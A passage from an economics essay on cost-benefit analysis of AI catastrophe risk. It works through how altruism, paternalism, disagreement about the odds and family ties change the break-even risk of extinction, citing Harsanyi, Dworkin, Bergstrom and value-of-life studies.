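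Counting the whole population makes the result very sensitive to whether m is exactly zero. The multiplier always lies between 1 and the ratio s/m, and it approaches that ratio as the population grows. In the earlier example of a country of 300 million, each person gives every fellow citizen's safety a weight of one in a million. If nobody cares about others' money, the break-even risk is 0.004%, as before. If people give others' money a weight of one in a hundred million, the multiplier drops from about 301 to 75 and the break-even risk is 0.017%. If that weight is one in two million, the multiplier is just under 2 and the break-even risk is back up to 0.64%.

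An analyst therefore shouldn't estimate only people's concern for strangers' safety and assume that they put no weight on strangers' incomes. The ratio of the two weights matters, and Long's survey put it at about two, so a multiplier in the hundreds would need much better evidence than anyone has produced that people are completely indifferent to strangers' incomes. Such indifference is also hard to square with concern for strangers' survival, because income buys food, medical care and safer housing.

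The formula also assumes that the planner has already set taxes so that taking a dollar from anyone does the same total harm. This causes trouble when concern is lopsided. Suppose Alice values a dollar of Bob's at $1.50 of her own and Bob cares much less about hers. A planner would move money from Alice to Bob, and Alice would probably have given it to him already. If the analyst puts these weights into the general formula without moving the money first, the result may be nonsense. Long gives an example of two people who wish each other well but have a multiplier of −1.2, which would mean that they would pay for somebody to die. A pair's multiplier can be negative only if exactly one of them values the other's money above their own.

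### Lives that AI might save

The multiplier applies to all changes in survival, including the longer lives people might gain from AI, as in Jones's case where AI halves the ordinary death rate. A person who cares only about others' survival is indifferent to whether they get richer, but she would be glad if AI cured their cancers.

Suppose A, B and C each expect half of their gain as longer life through better health and half as money. Their private gains still add up to $320,000, but concern for one another now doubles only the $160,000 that comes as longer life. The total gain is $480,000 against a loss of $50 million in a catastrophe, so the break-even risk is 0.96%. If the whole gain came as longer life, the doubling would apply equally to both sides and the break-even risk would return to 1.28%. An analyst who applies a safety multiplier to the deaths AI might cause but not to the deaths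 it might prevent is again counting concern on only one side. To correct this, the analyst needs a forecast that separates health benefits from other gains, which income forecasts don't do.

### Objecting on someone else's behalf

The arithmetic shows what follows if people's concern for each other is limited to survival, but not whether a public decision should give weight to that concern. At a 1% risk, A can pay B $10,000 and C $40,000 out of her gains. Their positions are then as follows, in thousands of dollars:

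| | Own gain less own risk, after payments | Concern for the others' survival | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| B | +10 | −75 | −65 |
| C | +10 | −100 | −90 |

Each of the three accepts the risk to their own life at the price offered, but rejects the project because of the risk to the other two, who accept theirs. Finkel, in *The Limits of Self-Interest*, a law-journal article that favours taking wider account of such concern, says a paternalistic altruist wants a fellow citizen to live longer even at a cost the citizen would prefer not to bear. Long, who also favours counting this concern, says such altruists would tax others more heavily for safety than those others would tax themselves.

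One reply is that nobody is overruled in this example, because all three prefer no AI once they consider everything they care about. Even in the case without payments, where A favours the project by $25,000, B and C could each pay her $15,000 to give it up, and all three would be better off in their own judgment. This reply works as long as the people who want the extra safety pay for it, but it fails when the government spreads the cost evenly. C would pay at most $50,000 to remove a 1% risk to C's own life. If A and B's concern persuades the government to spend more than that on C's safety, and C has to pay a share, then C is paying for more safety than C wanted so that A and B can feel better. C is also the poorest of the three and might have had better uses for the money.

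A's reason for minding also matters. She may depend on C's earnings, or she may miss C if C dies. That loss is her own, so it belongs among her private values, and C's willingness to take the risk doesn't reduce it. Giving C money beforehand doesn't make up for it either, so this kind of loss can look like safety-only concern in a survey. But if A simply thinks that C values C's own life too little, the argument for counting her view is much weaker. C knows more about C's life than she does, and an analyst who accepts her view here would also have to accept her views on C's diet.

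Brady makes the longest case in the legal literature for counting safety-focused concern. He observes that Americans gave more than 15 million units of blood in 2004, all but 132,000 of them for no particular patient. He cites Kenneth Arrow's 1963 remark that people seem more eager to improve others' health than other parts of their welfare. Cash made up less than 10% of US aid to families in 2002, and most of the rest came as medical care, food and housing. In a 2007 survey by Jacobsson and colleagues, 360 students could give a poor diabetic patient either money or nicotine patches. They knew the patient preferred the money, but 90% offered the patches.

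This is fair evidence that people aren't pure altruists about health. But full counting requires that they be indifferent to others' incomes, and the evidence doesn't show that. Food and housing aid relieve poverty as well as protect health, and legislators may prefer them to cash because they worry about fraud or about discouraging work. The students chose how to spend a gift. A safety tax is closer to taking money from the patient to buy the patches, which nobody asked the students to do.

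Brady recommends counting this concern only in part, by raising the official value of a life by 10% to 40%, a range he takes from Jones-Lee's 1992 paper. He shows that the change could reverse some decisions. One example is a rule on power-station emissions that cross state lines, which by one of EPA's two methods cost $1 billion and brought benefits of $700 million. Brady calculates that benefits 43% higher would have justified the rule. That is slightly above his range, and he raises all the benefits although roughly a fifth of them were not lives saved, so the value of the lives would have had to rise by more than half. His better example is EPA's 2006 limits on fine particles. In the western states outside California, their costs exceeded the benefits by $20 million to $100 million, and an increase of 2.5% to 15% would have closed the gap.

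He also argues that because deaths are irreversible, it is better to overestimate the value of life than to underestimate it. This is a reasonable precaution for a rule on air pollution, but it works less well for AI, since delaying AI may also lead to irreversible deaths.

Finkel's argument is mainly about scale. Economists typically estimate the value of a statistical life from choices in which someone pays about $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk. Regulators spend $10 million to $1 billion to prevent between ten and 10,000 deaths, and this joint effort brings out people's wish to help one another and sometimes their reluctance to pay for strangers. Finkel wants policymakers to have both the self-interested figure and the wider one. That seems the most useful proposal for AI, where the gap between the two can be large. Reporting 1.28% with private values and 0.64% with safety-only concern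 shows how much depends on a disputed value judgement, which a single figure in between would hide.

### What governments count

Government agencies have mostly kept to private values. *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life* (Dickie, 2018) reports that agencies in the United States, Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere routinely use a value of life that measures how people trade their own wealth for their own safety. In Britain, the Department for Transport's value for a prevented road death, about £2 million in the early 2020s, derives from surveys that mainly asked people about risks and injuries to themselves, so the department has not adopted a safety multiplier, although it funded the work behind Jones-Lee's theorem.

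American guidance states the theory more explicitly. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for regulatory analysis, dates from 2003 and was restored in 2025, when the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's revision. It tells agencies that general concern for others adds equally to benefits and costs, so they needn't measure it. If they have evidence of selective altruism, they should include it specifically, in both benefits and costs. In the formula, this means agencies should estimate s and m separately when they have reason to think they differ.

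According to Finkel, EPA favoured a survey that would isolate concern for other people's safety, the part that belongs in the sum. The survey tells respondents how a policy would improve other people's health and asks them to assume that everybody else pays a tax equal to what the policy is worth to the person paying. If Bob pays $100 for safety he values at $100, he considers himself no better off. A purely altruistic Alice would then pay nothing extra for his sake, but someone who cares only about his safety would. Any extra that respondents offer is therefore the safety-focused part of their concern. The method is elegant, but it is demanding for people who may already struggle with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

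Recent American practice has moved away from this kind of refinement. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that EPA estimated the industry's savings from looser controls on plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen, but declined to estimate the health benefits people would lose. The agency also gave no estimate of the health effects when it adopted weaker limits for municipal waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024. Leaving out the value of people's own lives is a larger error than miscounting their concern for others.

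### When people disagree about the odds

A person can respect everything another person wants and still override their judgement if the two disagree about the risk. Such disagreement is likely with AI, where even experts' estimates of the danger vary widely.

Suppose Alice and Bob each stand to gain $100,000 from AI and each value their lives at $10 million. Alice thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1.5%, and Bob thinks it is 0.1%. By their own estimates, AI makes Alice $50,000 worse off and Bob $90,000 better off. Alice cares about Bob's welfare, including both his money and his survival, as much as her own. Bob cares only about himself. The total depends on whose risk estimate Alice uses when she considers Bob's welfare.

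| | Alice uses Bob's estimate for Bob | Alice uses her own estimate for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, for herself | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Alice, for Bob | +$90,000 | −$50,000 |
| Bob, for himself | +$90,000 | +$90,000 |
| Total | +$130,000 | −$10,000 |

If Alice respects Bob's view of his own prospects, she is a pure altruist in Bergstrom's sense and the project looks attractive. If she uses her own estimate of his prospects, as most people in her position would, the total is negative. Her concern covers Bob's money as fully as his life, but it works like paternalism because she doesn't value the project for him as he does.

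Payments can't make the project acceptable to both Alice and Bob in that case, although it passes the private-values test by $40,000. If Bob gives Alice $60,000, both gain by their private values. But Alice values a dollar of Bob's as much as one of her own, so moving money between them does nothing for her, and she still values the project at −$100,000 however they divide the gains. Bergstrom's guarantee that any project with enough private value can be made to suit everybody fails when an altruist judges someone else's interests by her own beliefs.

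Each total amounts to a weighted average of the two estimates. The private-values test counts each estimate once, which gives 0.8%, below the 1% at which both of them would break even. When Alice uses her own estimate for Bob, hers counts twice and his once, and the average rises to 1.03%, just above break-even. When she uses his estimate for him, the average is 0.57%. Alice's concern for Bob therefore gives one estimate extra weight for reasons unrelated to who forecasts better. If Bob cared about Alice as much as she cares about him, the two estimates would again have equal weight, and the total would be +$80,000, twice the private figure, whether both used their own estimate for the other person or both used the other person's.

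Even so, Alice's position is easier to defend than that of someone who objects to the price C puts on C's life. Bob wants to stay alive as much as she does, and he would oppose AI too if he believed her estimate. They disagree about a fact, and at most one of them can be right. If the risk is 1.5%, they lose $100,000 between them, even though Bob expected to benefit. An analyst who adds up valuations based on incompatible forecasts is therefore counting a factual error along with people's preferences, whether or not altruism is involved.

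The solution is to measure people's values separately from their forecasts. Alice and Bob have the same break-even risk, 1%, because they agree about the gains and about the value of their lives. An analyst can ask each of them how large a known risk they would accept, add up the answers, and compare the group's break-even risk with a single estimate of the danger. A survey that asks only whether AI is worth the risk, or what people would pay to make it safer, mixes each person's forecast with their values. Alice's answer would also mix her forecast with Bob's values.

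## Choosing which preferences enter a utilitarian sum

The sums so far have been in dollars, and they show whether the people who gain from AI could pay the people who lose. A utilitarian wants to know which choice produces the most total welfare, whether or not anyone pays. When A and B each cared about C at a weight of one half, the altruistic total broke even at 1.13%, which was too low as a test of what the three could agree on. But 1.13% might be the right answer for a utilitarian, who isn't looking for an agreement. That depends on whether A's and B's concern for C belongs in the sum.

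Adding up people's welfare requires a common scale, and economists call a person's place on it her utility. An extra dollar usually adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one. To keep the figures comparable with the earlier ones, we assume for now that a dollar adds the same utility for A, B and C, so we can use gains and losses in dollars to represent gains and losses in utility.

### Harsanyi's theorem

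The economist John Harsanyi began *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by acknowledging that critics had discredited the simple idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any mathematical function that suited one's ethical views. Harsanyi showed that two assumptions greatly narrow the choice of function.

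He assumed that every person, and society too, ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. He also assumed what economists call the Pareto principle, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* gives in two parts. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these assumptions it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

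W = c_A U_A + c_B U_B + c_C U_C.

Roughly, if two prospects are equally good for everyone, the Pareto principle makes them equally good for society, so W can depend only on the individual utilities. The value of a coin toss between two outcomes is exactly halfway between their values, both for each person and for society. W must therefore change in fixed proportion to each person's utility, and only a weighted sum does that. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that economists and philosophers have argued ever since about the result's ethical meaning and its neglect of fairness.

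Mori (2026) notes in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* that Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. The obvious choice is to set them all to one.

*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) derives the weighted sum without assuming that utilities are selfish, though it also argues that the theorem is of limited use as an argument for average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Which utilities enter the sum therefore depends on what "better for everyone" means. If it means that each person's own life goes better, the theorem leads to a sum of private utilities. If it means that everyone prefers the prospect, all things considered, the theorem leads to a sum of overall utilities, which include each person's concern for others.

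If only private utilities count, the Pareto principle requires society to treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, the equivalence that troubled Jones. Society can treat the extinction risk as worse if overall utilities count and people themselves think it is worse.

### Weights nobody chose

Let v_i be person i's private utility, as in Bergstrom's test, and let U_i be her overall utility. Suppose she gives each other person j's private utility a weight of a_ij:

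U_i = v_i + the sum of a_ij v_j over everyone else.

Now add up the U_i with equal weights. A's private utility appears once in U_A, a second time in U_B, multiplied by B's concern for A, and a third time in U_C, multiplied by C's concern for A. The total weight on person j's private utility is therefore

1 + the sum of a_ij over everyone who cares about j.

The analyst gives each person's preferences a weight of one, but the effective weights differ because people care about some more than others. The table shows the effective weights of A, B and C when two of them each care about the third at a weight of one half.

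| Who attracts concern | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Total gain | Total loss in a catastrophe | Group's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | $320,000 | $25 million | 1.28% |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | $520,000 | $35 million | 1.49% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | $420,000 | $35 million | 1.20% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | $340,000 | $30 million | 1.13% |
| All three equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | $640,000 | $50 million | 1.28% |

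The group's break-even risk is an average of the three people's own break-even risks (2%, 1% and 0.4%), weighted by each person's value of life times their hidden weight. Pure concern can therefore move the group's figure anywhere between 0.4% and 2%, depending on who receives it, but not outside that range.

The more people care about someone, the more that person counts in the total, with no obvious limit. A singer with ten million fans, each of whom gives her welfare a weight of one in a thousand, would count about as much as 10,000 people without friends. Someone with a serious illness and no family may have more to gain from AI than almost anyone, but would count less than a healthy person with five devoted children. Mori raises the same worry about people with many friends or large families.

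An analyst could also easily mistake the hidden weight behind the 1.13% for C for a deliberate one. If an extra dollar adds twice as much utility for C because C is poor, a utilitarian doubles C's gain and loss and also gets $340,000 / $30 million, or 1.13%. She doubles them because of C's needs. The hidden weight produces the same number because A and B happen to be fond of C. If they were fond of each other instead, C's gain and loss would count for less, even though C would be just as poor.

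Hidden weights matter only if they are unequal, and in a large population they may partly even out. In *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, Eden studies a model in which people care about their descendants and society adds up the utilities of past, present and future people. If the population grows at a constant rate, concern for descendants doesn't change the social ranking of policies, because each generation passes on the same proportion of concern as it receives. For AI, the analyst would need to know whether people with many friends and relatives have a higher break-even risk than isolated people. If both groups have the same one, the total stays at the private figure even if the weights are unequal.

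### Caring about people who care

Concern can also be layered, as when A is happy that C is happy that B is well. In Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, each person's utility depends on other people's overall utilities. Suppose everyone gives everyone else's overall utility the same weight, b. Then

U_i = v_i + b × (the sum of everyone else's U).

Write S for the sum of all n overall utilities and V for the sum of the private ones. Each person's utility appears once on its own account and b times in the utility of each of the other n − 1 people, so S = V + b(n − 1)S, which gives

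S = V / (1 − b(n − 1)).

With three people and b = 1/4, total utility is twice the private total. If A gains $100 privately, B and C are pleased, A is pleased that they are pleased, and so on. The effects shrink at each step and add up to $120 for A and $40 each for B and C. Everyone's private utility is multiplied by the same factor, so the break-even risk remains 1.28%.

If b is too large, the effects grow at each step instead of shrinking. With three people, b must be below 1/2. At b = 0.6, the formula turns a private gain of $1 for each person into a utility of −5 for each, and an analyst who trusted it would conclude that AI is worth having only at risks above 1.28%. In general, b must be below 1/(n − 1), which is about 3 in a billion for the 340 million people of the United States. Bergstrom studies when a system like this gives each person one consistent ranking of outcomes, and shows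 that the well-behaved systems fit the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. This means that, once everyone's utility is in suitable units, each person's weight on her own utility must exceed the total weight she puts on other people's.

A limit of 3 in a billion seems to rule out any noticeable concern for strangers, but it doesn't. When the extra steps are worked out, a person with weight b on everyone's overall utility acts as if she gave each other person's private utility a weight of

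a = b / (1 − b(n − 2)).

As b approaches its limit, a approaches one, so she cares about every stranger as much as herself. In a country of 340 million, a weight of one in a million on strangers' private utility corresponds to a b only 0.3% below the limit. So b can't be taken directly from a survey in which people state how much they would give up for a stranger. An analyst who used one in a million as b itself would get a multiplier of −1/339 and count everybody's gains as losses.

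When concern is unequal, caring about overall utility also lets one person's utility affect others indirectly. Suppose B gives A's overall utility a weight of one half, and C gives B's the same weight. C doesn't care about A directly, but A's private utility still affects C's overall utility through B's. The total weights on the private utilities of A, B and C become 1.75, 1.5 and 1, and the group's break-even risk rises to 1.39%. If A cares about B and B cares about C instead, the break-even risk falls to 1.14%.

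### The case for leaving concern out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to sums like these in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He argued that everyone has a right to equal consideration when society shares out goods, which requires respecting personal preferences but ignoring external ones, because external preferences lead to double counting. For A, B and C, this means using the private sum, which gives a break-even risk of 1.28% regardless of who cares about whom.

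Ill will makes Dworkin's argument stronger. Suppose A and B each wish C harm, with a weight of one half. C's hidden weight is then zero, so C's death no longer counts and the group's break-even risk rises to $300,000 / $20 million, or 1.5%. If the ill will were any stronger, C's death would count as a benefit.

Harsanyi dealt with this case by excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the sum. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he reasoned that our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. His rule removes A's and B's ill will and brings the group back to 1.28%. But it keeps their affection, since helping A to help C is compatible with goodwill towards both, so popular people still have more influence than lonely ones.

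Harsanyi also separated personal preferences from moral ones, using "personal" more broadly than Dworkin did. A person's personal preferences guide her daily life and naturally favour herself, her family and her friends. Her moral preferences are the ones she would have if she judged impartially, for example by imagining that she had an equal chance of being anybody. Personal preferences go into the utilitarian sum, and moral preferences are supposed to agree with the result. This gives an analyst a reason to leave out one kind of objection to AI. If C says that it is wrong for anyone to gamble with humanity, whatever the odds, he is proposing a different answer to the question the sum is meant to settle. Adding his disapproval to the losses would treat that opinion as a harm to him. If C says instead that he is afraid for his sister, his fear counts under Harsanyi's rule.

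Mori defends a position between Dworkin's and full inclusion. He starts from what he calls individual sovereignty, the principle that society defers to a person when a choice affects only that person's own prospects. If society also ranks risks by expected utility, and no one minds whether their own fate coincides with other people's, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of private utilities, and concern for others can affect only the weights. To set the weights, Mori proposes that everyone state how they would trade an improvement for one person against an improvement for another, and that society use the geometric mean of their answers.

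This doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of popular people. Suppose B and C each give A a weight of 0.5, and every other weight on someone else is 0.1. A rates her own interests at ten times B's, B rates A's at half his own, and C rates A's at five times B's. The geometric mean is the cube root of 10 × 0.5 × 5, or about 2.9, so A's private utility counts 2.9 times as much as B's and, by the same calculation, C's. The group's break-even risk is 1.59%. Adding up the three overall utilities instead gives A only 1.7 times as much weight as each of the others, and a break-even risk of 1.43%. Mori acknowledges that his method also passes on any prejudice people have about race, gender or class.

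### What it costs to leave concern out

The simplest objection to excluding concern for others is that people do care about one another, and a government that serves them should care about what they want. Manski (2025) argues that economists have often assumed, for simplicity, that everyone is self-centred. He holds that social welfare functions should express people's actual preferences, including those about how a society shares its income. An analyst who replaces someone's real preferences with simpler ones is no longer reporting what that person thinks of AI.

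The replacement can also lead the analyst to reject something everyone wants. Suppose B and C each care about A with a weight of 0.7, and the risk of catastrophe is 1.3%. The results, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| | Private result | Concern for A | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +70 | 0 | +70 |
| B | −30 | +49 | +19 |
| C | −45 | +49 | +4 |
| Total | −5 | +98 | +93 |

All three prefer AI even without any payments, yet the private sum comes out against it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell make a general version of this objection. According to Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), they claim that any measure of welfare that doesn't rest solely on individuals' utilities will sometimes violate the Pareto principle. Mori accepts that his own method sometimes violates it.

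How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. In this pattern of concern, the private sum can contradict a unanimous group only if the others' weights on A add up to more than one, and here they add up to 1.4. With weights that high, B and C would each gladly give A 50 cents so that she could have a dollar, and they could do so without AI. If they had kept giving until they no longer wanted to, their combined weight on A's next dollar would have fallen to one, and the private sum could no longer contradict all three about a small project. Cases like this probably occur in families, but it's hard to imagine everyone in a whole country agreeing on an AI policy.

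The Pareto principle has a stronger consequence in large populations, even if nobody ever agrees on an actual policy, because Harsanyi's theorem applies it to every possible prospect. In the earlier example of a country of 300 million, where each person gives each fellow citizen a weight of one in a million, everyone receives a total weight of about 301, of which 300 comes from strangers. *The ethical mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio, 2025) shows that a social ranking that respects the Pareto principle must closely match people's ethical views about others, so people's dislike of inequality among strangers tightly limits how society may treat inequality. Likewise, if people are paternalistic about others' choices, society has to be paternalistic too.

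With AI, counting concern for strangers lowers the break-even risk for these 300 million people to 0.004% if their concern for strangers extends only to survival. Dworkin's rule keeps it at 1.28%. A defender of the Pareto principle has to accept 0.004%, even though people value their own lives no more than before and each person's concern for any given stranger is tiny. Most people would find it strange for such faint feelings to outweigh everyone's interest in their own lives and incomes. It is less strange if the feelings reflect a considered view that nobody should impose this kind of risk on strangers, but then they are moral preferences in Harsanyi's sense, and he would leave them out.

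Cases of self-sacrifice often make people reluctant to ignore concern for others. Suppose C is A's father and gives her gains and losses half the weight of his own. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, he privately loses $30,000 and she gains $100,000, so he is $20,000 ahead once he counts half of her gain. An analyst who uses private utilities records C as a loser and might recommend against AI for his sake, even though he wants to make the sacrifice.

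The example also supports the opposite conclusion. Mori asks whether a wealthy person who votes for higher taxes on the wealthy is better off when they pass, since she prefers the policy but has less to spend. If welfare means whatever a person prefers, all things considered, then C can't make a sacrifice for A, because getting what he wants makes him better off by definition. It seems more accurate to say that C is worse off and doesn't mind. A utilitarian who is adding up welfare should use C's private utility, which describes how AI affects him. A government deciding whether it owes him compensation should ask for his overall preference, which describes whether he agrees to those effects. The two uses conflict only if someone adds C's consent to the total as though it were extra welfare.

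Leaving out all external preferences also creates a problem specific to extinction. Dworkin's rule excludes the wish that humanity should have a future, because it is a preference about what happens to other people. Humanity's future can't count as a value in its own right under Harsanyi's theorem either, because the Pareto principle makes moral evaluation depend only on individuals and gives no weight to what Harsanyi calls "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural ...".

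### Telling the two kinds of preference apart

An analyst who decides to leave out concern for others must first identify it in people's preferences. Mori gives an example in which three people must occupy three houses, one each. If person 1 moves from her favourite house to her second choice, somebody else must move too. If she dislikes the change, her ranking of the possible arrangements cannot show whether the reason is her own house or what happened to her neighbours. The rule that society should defer to each person about her own house then has no effect, because no choice affects only one person's house. A fourth, empty house would solve the problem, since one person could move without disturbing the others.

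Extinction from AI is like the three houses. If everyone dies in the same catastrophe, A never chooses between a risk to herself and a risk to B and C, so an analyst can't tell from her answers about extinction how much she minds each. Her earlier answer of 1.5% would be equally consistent with her valuing her own life at $13.3 million and having no concern for anyone else. To divide the sum, an analyst needs evidence about risks that fall on A alone.

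Wages for dangerous jobs are evidence of how people value their own safety, which is a good reason to use them to estimate private values when the question is about AI. But the pay a worker demands can reflect his family's interests as well as his own. Chang lists personal preferences based on external ones among the preferences an analyst might remove. For example, a miner may want to live mainly so that he can pay for his daughter's schooling. Dworkin's rule would still count all the pay he demands, because the demand concerns his own life.

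## Separating concern for family from concern for oneself

The miner's wife may also affect the pay he demands, for example by objecting to a dangerous shift. If she does, an analyst who then adds the family's concern to that pay counts it twice.

Suppose A's household pays $1,000 for a device that cuts her risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which implies a value of $10 million for her life. A would have paid $700 on her own, and the other $300 came from her husband, who wants her to live. An analyst who later asks him what her safety is worth to him, and adds his $300 to the household's $1,000, would count the $300 twice and raise the value of A's life to $13 million. Making the same mistake for B and C as well would lower the group's break-even risk from 1.28% to 0.98%.

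A wage or a receipt doesn't show whose preferences within the household it reflects. *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019) reports that most researchers assume a household pools its money and acts on a single set of preferences. An analyst who accepts that assumption should treat the payment as the household's total and add nothing for the relatives who live there. Bergstrom similarly classes what parents would pay for their own children's health as a private value.

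### How a family changes the value of one's own life

Cropper and Sussman (1988), in *Families and the Economics of Risks to Life*, found that the usual economic model predicts that people with families will pay less for their own safety than single people. In the model, a head of household gets satisfaction from his own spending and from his dependants' spending. If he dies, they can live on his savings and life insurance, which makes dying less bad for him. In the extreme case, he values their spending equally whether he is alive or dead, so by dying he loses only his own consumption. Because he shares his income with them, he consumes less than a single person with the same earnings, and so would pay less to stay alive.

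Cropper and Sussman estimated how strongly people care about what they leave behind by comparing the model's predictions with American survivors' benefits and life insurance cover. The best fit gave dependants' spending after the head's death about 75% of the weight it had while he was alive. With that weight, a head of household aged 30 to 70 would pay less than three-quarters as much as a similar single person for the same safety.

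But when Jones-Lee and colleagues surveyed people about traffic accidents, married people offered 7% to 28% more than single people. Cropper and Sussman therefore added a "family existence value", the pleasure of having a family regardless of what it spends. They set this value so that the head of a family would pay about 25% more than a single person. It made up about 40% of what he would pay at ages 25 to 40, and 53% at age 60.

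If a single person values his life at $8 million, a married man of 35 values his at $10 million, about $6 million for spending and $4 million for the company of his family. The 40% family share was set to make the model match one survey, so it is a rough guide at best. Later evidence suggests that the effect depends on the children's ages. *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions* reports that younger parents would pay more than non-parents to reduce their own health risks, and more with each additional young child. Middle-aged adults would pay less if they had teenagers at home, and less still with each additional one.

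### What parents pay for their children's safety

Children earn no wages for dangerous work, so economists ask parents or other adults to value risks to children. Robinson and colleagues looked for studies that valued adults' and children's risks by the same method. Five surveys and two studies of purchases met their criteria, though they couldn't get a usable ratio between the values for children and adults from one of the surveys, on leukaemia.

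| Study | Value of a child's life relative to an adult's |
|---|---|
| Parents in Milan, several risks | 1.2 |
| Parents in Mississippi, skin cancer | 1.6 or 2.9, depending on the treatment of delay |
| US adults, food poisoning and car accidents | 1.8 |
| French adults, food poisoning | 3.0 |
| US buyers of bicycle helmets | 0.7 |
| US car buyers | 1.0 |

They gave little weight to the two studies of purchases, which used older data and untested methods. The helmet result reverses if children's helmets are assumed to last two years and adults' eight, instead of four years each. The surveys alone give a range of 1.2 to 3.0, with a midpoint of 2.1. According to Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *High Values to Reduce Children's Risks*, the range in the published version of the review is 0.6 to 2.9, with most estimates above 1.5.

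Andersson and Lindberg got similar answers in the Swedish city of Örebro. They asked different groups how much they would pay to rent a device that would remove the risk of death or severe injury in the city's traffic. Respondents valued a child's safety at two to three times their own. But the group asked about protecting the whole household offered only 70% to 85% more than people asked about themselves alone. Adding the separate values for one adult and one child would give three to four times the adult's own value, about twice what respondents offered for the whole household. The groups weren't identical, since the questionnaires about children went to mothers, but the gap is a good reason not to estimate the value of a family's safety by adding separate values for each member.

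American regulators have argued about whether valuing children's lives more highly than adults' is double counting. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued guidance that valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) cancelled it, citing a mismatch with other federal guidance, among other problems. In a press release, CPSC (2026) described the method as "double-counting the lives of children".

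The guidance counted each child once, at a higher rate, so it did not double count in the sense that matters for adding up values. An analyst would double count by giving the child a value of $10 million and then adding the parents' payment for the same child. Parents' payments are a reasonable substitute for the child's own private value, because children can't weigh small risks against money and parents have to do it for them. A parent who buys safety for her daughter also spends money that might have gone to the daughter later, so she has some reason to weigh both sides as the daughter would.

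If a fifth of a population were children whose lives counted at 2.1 times the adult value, the total value of life would be 22% higher than if children's lives counted the same as adults'. A break-even risk of 1.28% would fall to 1.05%, assuming children gained as much from AI as adults did. Children may gain more, because they have longer to enjoy higher incomes, so an analyst who raises the value of their lives should also check the forecast of their gains.

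### When nobody survives to grieve

Suppose Alice and Bob each value their own lives at $10 million, of which $3 million is for the pleasure of living with the other. If Bob alone dies, he loses $10 million and Alice loses the pleasure of living with him, worth $3 million to her. The total loss is $13 million, as it would be if Alice died instead. An evaluation of a road-safety programme that might save one of them should count the full $13 million.

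If both spouses die in the same catastrophe, the loss is $20 million, not $26 million, because neither survives to miss the other. The value each puts on their own life already includes the company they would have had, so adding grief to the cost of extinction counts the value of the marriage twice.

Sometimes the measured value already includes the grief, and the analyst has to subtract it. If the $300 from A's husband reflects the loneliness and lost income he would face without her, it doesn't belong in the cost of a catastrophe that kills them both. A's life then counts for $7 million. The same reduction for B and C lowers the total value of life from $25 million to $17.5 million and raises the group's break-even risk to 1.83%. The 30% is only an illustration, and wage studies may include much less. If the husband instead wants A to live for her own sake, his concern still applies even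 if he would die too. Whether it belongs in the sum depends on whether he also cares about her gains, as with any other altruist.

Other costs of ordinary deaths also disappear in an extinction. Robinson and colleagues note that analysts may add costs that fall on third parties, such as medical bills that insurers pay and care that relatives provide. An extinction would leave no insurers or relatives to bear these costs.

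Provision for survivors has the opposite effect. The married man in Cropper and Sussman's model values his own and his family's spending at only $6 million, partly because his family could still spend money if he died. In a catastrophe nobody inherits, so under the model's assumptions about how satisfaction rises with spending, his loss would return to roughly the single person's $8 million, making his life worth $12 million in total. If every value of life in the group rose by a fifth, the break-even risk would fall from 1.28% to 1.07%.

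But the extra $2 million is his pleasure in his wife's and children's future spending. If the sum includes them with their own values of life, it already counts what they would lose. Adding the $2 million as well would count his concern for their losses but not his pleasure in what AI would bring them. The analyst should add it only if the dependants are missing from the sum, for example because the sum covers only working adults.

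### Individual deaths and human extinction

People who die an ordinary death can leave behind children, and perhaps work or a name that others remember, but extinction leaves none of these. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents a model that distinguishes the two kinds of death.

In each period of their model, humanity dies out with probability M. If it survives, each individual dies with probability m, and births add to the population at a rate b. A discount factor gives the weight of the next period's welfare relative to this period's. A selfish person cares only whether she will be alive, so her discount factor is

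(1 − M)(1 − m).

She doesn't distinguish between dying alone and dying with everyone else. The head of a dynasty adds up the welfare of all the family's members, including those not yet born, so births can make up for deaths:

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b).

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and the factor is 1 − M. The dynasty's prospects then depend only on the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider a genetic lineage, where births only partly replace deaths because a child carries half of each parent's genes.

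They find that a planner who adds up everyone's welfare has the same discount factor as the dynasty in the long run, but a different one at first. The early difference arises because their sum mistakenly treats each period's whole population as newborn, so it counts people again in every period they live through. If the sum counts only actual births as new lives, the planner's discount factor matches the dynasty's throughout.

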